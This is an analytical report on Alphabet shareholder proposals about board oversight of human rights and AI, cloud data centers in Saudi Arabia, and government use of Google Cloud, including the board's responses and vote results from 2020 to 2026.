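In 2023, shareholders had also suggested a separate committee for some risks, among other remedies. But the settlement explains the new committee much better than their proposal does.

The settlement explains why Alphabet created the new committee, but not why the wording no longer mentions human rights. The board says broad categories let committees be "nimble and flexible" as risks change. Competition, data privacy and sustainability disappeared along with human rights, which offers some support for this explanation. Even the charter of the committee that Alphabet created after an antitrust case does not mention competition. The company seems to have replaced a list of subjects with general categories rather than singling out human rights for removal.

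Human rights can still come under these categories. The Risk and Compliance Committee must periodically review risks from the company's positions on "social or political issues significant to the Company's operations," in the United States and abroad. But the charter now clearly covers a human rights issue only if directors decide it is a legal, policy, reputational or operational risk to Alphabet. The Guiding Principles start from the risk to people, which may be severe even when the company faces little risk.

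The new committee has the same three members as the Audit Committee. Roger Ferguson chairs both, and the other members are R. Martin Chávez and Robin Washington. The Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025 and the new committee met once, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The new committee must now meet at least four times a year.

### The 2026 proposal on AI

SHARE then filed a proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan, joined by the asset manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA Pension. They asked the board to amend the Audit Committee's charter so that the committee would formally oversee how Alphabet develops and deploys AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others, and would discuss significant matters with the full board.

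In a press release, SHARE (2026) argued that the October changes had left no committee clearly responsible for human rights. In its letter to shareholders, it added that Alphabet's capital spending had risen from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, mostly on technical infrastructure, and cited a Glass Lewis survey which found that 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI oversight to a specific board committee.

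SHARE's most telling example was Google's 2025 change to its AI Principles, which dropped a commitment not to pursue certain harmful uses of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. SHARE said shareholders were left wondering whether the board had known about the change. In 2020 the board had cited the AI Principles, specifically their limits based on human rights, as a reason Alphabet did not need a human rights committee. Five years later the company had dropped both those limits and the charter wording. Investors who accepted the board's argument in 2020 had relied on a policy that management could change without asking them.

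The board answered in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement that all the directors oversee AI, "not just a single committee." The full board regularly discusses AI strategy. The Risk and Compliance Committee deals with legal, policy and reputational risks from AI "as needed," the Audit Committee deals with infrastructure, and the compensation committee deals with AI talent. The board also cited its technical expertise and the company's annual reports on responsible AI.

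It is reasonable for Alphabet's full board to oversee AI, because AI affects almost every product. The proponents' choice of the Audit Committee was also odd, since its charter has covered financial and infrastructure risks since October 2025. The Risk and Compliance Committee would have been a more natural choice to oversee AI and human rights.

But the board's answer leaves a gap, because the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly. If the full board directly oversees AI's risks to human rights, a literal reading of the charter would put them outside the committee's duties, even though the board also listed AI among the matters the committee handles. A sentence in either charter could settle this without limiting what else the directors discuss. SHARE welcomed the board's explanation but similarly objected that a reply to a shareholder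 proposal is no substitute for a charter.

The proposal received about 461 million votes for and 11.86 billion against, or 3.7% support, according to the Alphabet filing used in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The same analysis estimates support at 11.5% excluding all Class B votes, and about 10% excluding only the directors' and officers' votes.

Support was therefore far below the roughly 45% of independent votes that the 2020 committee proposal received, even though the 2026 request was milder. Other AI proposals drew some support that year. A request for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses for AI received about 12%, and one on AI-generated misinformation received about 9%. Some investors may have thought that the new Risk and Compliance Committee was enough, or that the Audit Committee was the wrong choice, but the vote totals cannot confirm either explanation.

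Alphabet created the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. This proposal cites the October changes, so the proponents must have written it afterwards, in response to them. It therefore could not have prompted Alphabet to create the committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that it did.

The proposal also fell short of 5% support, the lowest threshold for resubmission. If the current rule stays in place, Alphabet can keep a similar proposal off the ballot for the next three years.

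## What did shareholders ask about cloud data centers in Saudi Arabia and similar countries?

In 2022 and 2023 shareholders asked Alphabet to report on its plans to put cloud data centers in countries with poor human rights records, especially Saudi Arabia. Google said it had already acted on the findings of an independent assessment of the Saudi project, but it published neither the assessment nor a list of what it had done. By 2025 investors were asking less about where the data centers were and more about how governments used Google's technology.

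### Why location matters

Google Cloud rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. A cloud region is a geographic area where Google runs data centers for these customers. They often pick a nearby region for speed or because local law requires them to keep data in the country. Much of the data they store is about other people, such as a bank's clients or the users of a messaging app.

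A government can order the operator of a data center on its territory to hand over data. If the operator refuses, the government can seize equipment or arrest local staff. The operator can go to court, but that helps little where judges are not independent of the government. Keeping the servers elsewhere is only a partial defense, since a government can also pressure a company that only has an office in the country. Staffing also matters, because an employee with the right access can copy data without a legal order.

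Encryption reduces some of these risks. If Google keeps the keys outside the country, officials who seize the disks can't read them. A customer can also hold its own keys, so Google can't decrypt stored data without the customer's cooperation. But servers normally have to decrypt data to process it, and records of who connected and when may stay readable. Encryption also doesn't stop a government from ordering a local customer to hand over its own data, wherever that data is stored.

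### Who would run the Saudi region?

Google announced the Saudi cloud region in December 2020 with Aramco, the state-controlled Saudi oil company. Google said it would deploy and operate the region itself, and that a local reseller backed by Aramco would sell the services to businesses.

Critics described a larger role for Aramco. In their summary in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2022 Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Shareholder Proposals* (2022), the proponents said that Google would build and operate the data center in partnership with Aramco. A year later, the activist group SumOfUs (2023), now called Ekō, wrote in a letter to shareholders that Aramco itself would build the data center and hire most of the staff.

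A reseller handles sales and contracts, so it knows something about who the customers are, but a company that hires the technicians could put a government informant next to the servers. SumOfUs gave no source for its claim about staffing, and Google's announcement contradicts it. Even by Google's account, though, a state-controlled company had a commercial role in the project. Google also needed the deal to get regulatory clearance, according to a Bloomberg report that SumOfUs quotes.

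In February 2021, Human Rights Watch wrote to Google to ask how it would vet employees with access to data in the Saudi region, and how it would handle requests that were legal under Saudi law but violated international human rights standards. Google replied that an independent assessment had been done and that it had taken steps to address the matters identified, without saying what they were. In May 2021 a coalition of rights groups called on Google to halt the project, consult the people it might affect, and publish its findings. According to SumOfUs, 39 organizations sought the assessment and none received it. Google did not name the assessors, and in December 2021 it told a trade publication that it would not publish the assessment.

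### The proposal

SumOfUs filed the proposal on behalf of a shareholder, Mari Mennel-Bell. The group asked the board to commission a report on placing Google's cloud data centers in "countries of significant human rights concern" and on how Alphabet would reduce the harm. The company would publish the report within six months of the meeting and could leave out confidential information. SumOfUs did not ask Google in the proposal to cancel the Saudi cloud region or any other.

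The supporting statement, printed in Alphabet's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2022), named four countries and relied heavily on the US State Department's human rights reports:

| Country | Evidence in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Pervasive surveillance, and arrests and prosecutions for online activity |
| Indonesia | Up to 18 months in prison for insulting the president or officials online |
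| Qatar | Security forces interrogate people over tweets critical of officials |
| India | Frequent internet shutdowns, and a 69% rise in government requests to Google for user data in 2019 |

This evidence shows that the governments punish speech or want data, but not that a local data center would help them get it. The Indian figure, for example, counts requests for Google users' data, which the government can make whether or not Google Cloud has servers in Delhi. Google had already opened its cloud regions in Jakarta and Delhi before the 2022 vote, so a report on those two could have influenced safeguards but not the decision to open them.

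The filers' most detailed example was a spying case at Twitter. In November 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors accused them of looking up private information on the accounts of critics of the Saudi government. Abouammo stood trial in the United States, and in December 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. Ali al-Ahmed, a Saudi dissident who sued Twitter, told Business Insider that the breach had led to the killing, torture or disappearance of his sources in Saudi Arabia.

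SumOfUs argued that Google would be even more vulnerable with a data center in Saudi Arabia. The Twitter case is good evidence of what the Saudi government was willing to do, but the government did it without a local data center. A Saudi cloud region would also give the authorities a way to get data by legal order and a local workforce they can threaten directly. Human Rights Watch had asked Google about both risks.

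### What the board answered

In 2022 the board wrote that its "existing robust disclosures" made another report unnecessary. It said Google considers human rights when choosing locations and carries out due diligence before expanding to new ones. It pointed to Google's human rights website, its Transparency Report, a December 2021 blog post on cloud regions, and the Trusted Cloud Principles, commitments that Google and other cloud providers had agreed on in September 2021.

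The board cited the independent assessment of the Saudi region, "as noted in the proponent's supporting statement," as an example of disclosure. But the proponents had mentioned the assessment to complain that nobody outside the company could read it, so the board was treating the assessment's existence as disclosure of its findings.

The 2023 proposal was nearly identical, with an updated figure for India and more co-filers, including the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate, a Catholic order. The board changed its response more, adding references to a December 2022 blog post on human rights, a new review by the Global Network Initiative that found good-faith efforts, and a briefing from the head of the human rights program to the board's governance committee. It again cited the Audit Committee's charter, which still mentioned human rights at the time.

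The board also softened a passage in which it had come close to conceding the shareholders' premise. In 2022 it said that the Trusted Cloud Principles dealt with "the human rights concerns inherent in establishing data centers" where a government "is likely to restrict" users' rights. In 2023 it called these "human rights considerations" in countries where a government "may restrict" those rights.

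Neither version answered the questions about staff and Saudi legal orders. The Trusted Cloud Principles describe how the companies think governments should treat cloud customers, but they do not bind the Saudi authorities. SumOfUs, however, understated Alphabet's disclosures when it wrote that they amounted to a few paragraphs in two blog posts that never mention human rights. The December 2022 post that the board cited is titled "Our ongoing commitment to human rights."

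On whether Google's own standards required it to publish more, SumOfUs cited the official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles, which expects formal reporting where there is a risk of severe harm to human rights. That supports a public account of the main risks and Google's response to them, though not necessarily the release of the full assessment. Google might have had good reasons to withhold parts, since details of its security measures could help an attacker and frank criticism of the Saudi government could endanger local staff, but the board made neither argument. Google had already published a summary of an outside assessment of its celebrity recognition tool, and a similar summary for Saudi Arabia would have met most of the request for that country.

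### The votes in 2022 and 2023

The proposal received 17.31% support in 2022, according to PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Data Center Siting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Access Now's *Google's plans in Saudi Arabia* (2022) gives 17.06%, perhaps because its total includes abstentions.

SumOfUs put support among independent shareholders at 57.6%, excluding the votes of directors, officers and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive. Overall support was 17.31%, so if that figure is right, the excluded holders cast about 70% of all votes for or against the proposal. In 2023 the same group's shares came to about 66% of the votes cast on the repeat proposal, and those of the directors and officers alone to 61%. At these proportions, independent support in 2022 would have been about 51% if Schmidt is excluded and 45% if he is counted as independent. Lower turnout among other shareholders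 in 2022 would raise both figures. The claim of a majority is plausible, but it probably depends on treating Schmidt as an insider, as it did for the human rights committee proposal in 2020.

In 2023 the proposal received 1,670,256,263 votes for and 11,071,345,807 against, or 13.1% support, according to Alphabet. The table compares the two years, assuming that everyone in the excluded group voted against it.

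| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support rate | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Independent support, excluding directors and officers | about 45% | 33.8% |
| Independent support, also excluding Schmidt | 57.6% (SumOfUs), or about 51% at 2023 proportions | 38.7% |

By any of these measures, a substantial number of outside shareholders stopped supporting the proposal within a year. Few explained their votes. PRI's page on the 2023 proposal, *Human rights assessment of data center siting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, lists five investors that planned to vote for it and one that planned to vote against it. The opponent, the Spanish fund manager Kutxabank Gestion, gave no reason. The Italian manager Anima wanted more disclosure to help shareholders judge how Alphabet was managing the risks.

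The board's longer answer may have persuaded some investors, but support for human rights assessments at Alphabet seems to have fallen in general in 2023. The most popular such proposal received 23.1% in 2022, when it was about misinformation, and 18.0% in 2023, when it was about targeted advertising. In both years, the data center proposal drew about three-quarters as much support as the leading one. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but it suggests that the fall had little to do with data centers in particular.

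The 2023 result also fell short of the 15% required after a second vote, so Alphabet could exclude similar proposals for the next three years.

### The Saudi region after the votes

Google opened the cloud region in Dammam, on the Persian Gulf coast, in November 2023, five months after the second vote. In October 2024, Google Cloud and the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for an AI hub near the same city. The assessment that Google described to rights groups in 2021 almost certainly did not cover this project. Because due diligence is supposed to be continuous, the new partnership called for a new assessment of the risks.

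Alphabet has since faced a danger that the proposals did not mention. During the US military operations in Iran in 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard publicly named Alphabet's assets in the Middle East as possible targets for drone strikes, according to Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026). The firm wanted to know whether Alphabet had contingency plans to protect its staff and keep services running.

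### From where data centers stand to who uses them

A separate proposal at the 2022 meeting also raised the question of who uses Google's cloud, focusing on the company's work for military and other government customers. The board answered that Google Cloud did not design or deploy technology for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google dropped those commitments from its AI Principles in February 2025, which left investors more dependent on contracts they could not read.

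At the 2025 meeting, shareholders asked for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights harms. The request covered "conflict-affected and high-risk areas." It received 4.5% support, according to PRI, and an estimated 11.9% from independent shareholders, according to Jessop, writing for Reuters. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis opposed the proposal but backed one on targeted advertising, which received 14.3% at the same meeting. Its opposition may account for part of the gap.

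Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, led the next attempt with 34 co-filers. Their 2026 proposal asked for a report on gaps in Alphabet's oversight of the data that passes through Google Services and Google Cloud, and on how those gaps could help governments surveil, censor, profile and target people. The board replied that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and that a second report would be "duplicative."

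Investors then wrote to Alphabet to ask for a meeting. Forty-two organizations and 14 individuals signed the letter, which Jessop reported on April 29, 2026. Together they managed $1.15 trillion and owned about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, roughly 0.05% of the company. They raised Google's services to US immigration authorities, its operations in Saudi Arabia, and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Alphabet did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter. Lauren Compere of Boston Common, one of the co-filers, said that the company had repeatedly turned down chances to talk.

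The investors' main question was whether Google can see what a government does with its technology and step in if it finds abuse. Zevin Asset Management cited press reports that providers may see little of how governments use their infrastructure, and that some contracts may limit their ability to act. This concern conflicts with the earlier one about Saudi Arabia. Strong encryption and customer-held keys protect a customer's data from the host government and Google's own staff, but they also make it harder for Google to detect misuse when the customer is a government. A useful report would have to explain which controls Google applies to which customers.

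The supporting statement, excerpted by PRI, also cites a French privacy fine and a US jury award of $425 million against Google. These are less relevant because both concerned Google's handling of its own users' data, not a cloud customer's conduct. The statement's better point is that Alphabet's published risk disclosures do not discuss harm from customers' use of Google Cloud.

The Anti-Defamation League and its affiliate JLens, an investment adviser, urged shareholders to vote no, arguing that the focus on Project Nimbus singled out Israel. Zevin Asset Management answered that the request applied to every country and did not ask for an assessment of Nimbus. That is true of the resolution, which names no country. But the supporting statement uses Nimbus as an example, and the firm's letter to shareholders covers Israel at much greater length than Saudi Arabia, so the objection had some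 basis.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, also supported the proposal. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin said this showed the concern went beyond "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

On June 5, 2026, the proposal received about 744 million votes for and 11.59 billion against, or 6.0% support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates 18.5% support without the Class B votes, and removing only the directors' and officers' votes gives about 16%. That was higher than in 2025 but less than half the independent support the data center proposal received in 2023. The result clears the 5% minimum for resubmitting a proposal that has been voted on once. If Alphabet successfully argued that the 2025 and 2026 proposals dealt with the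 same subject, the minimum would be 15%, and the company could leave the next one off the ballot.
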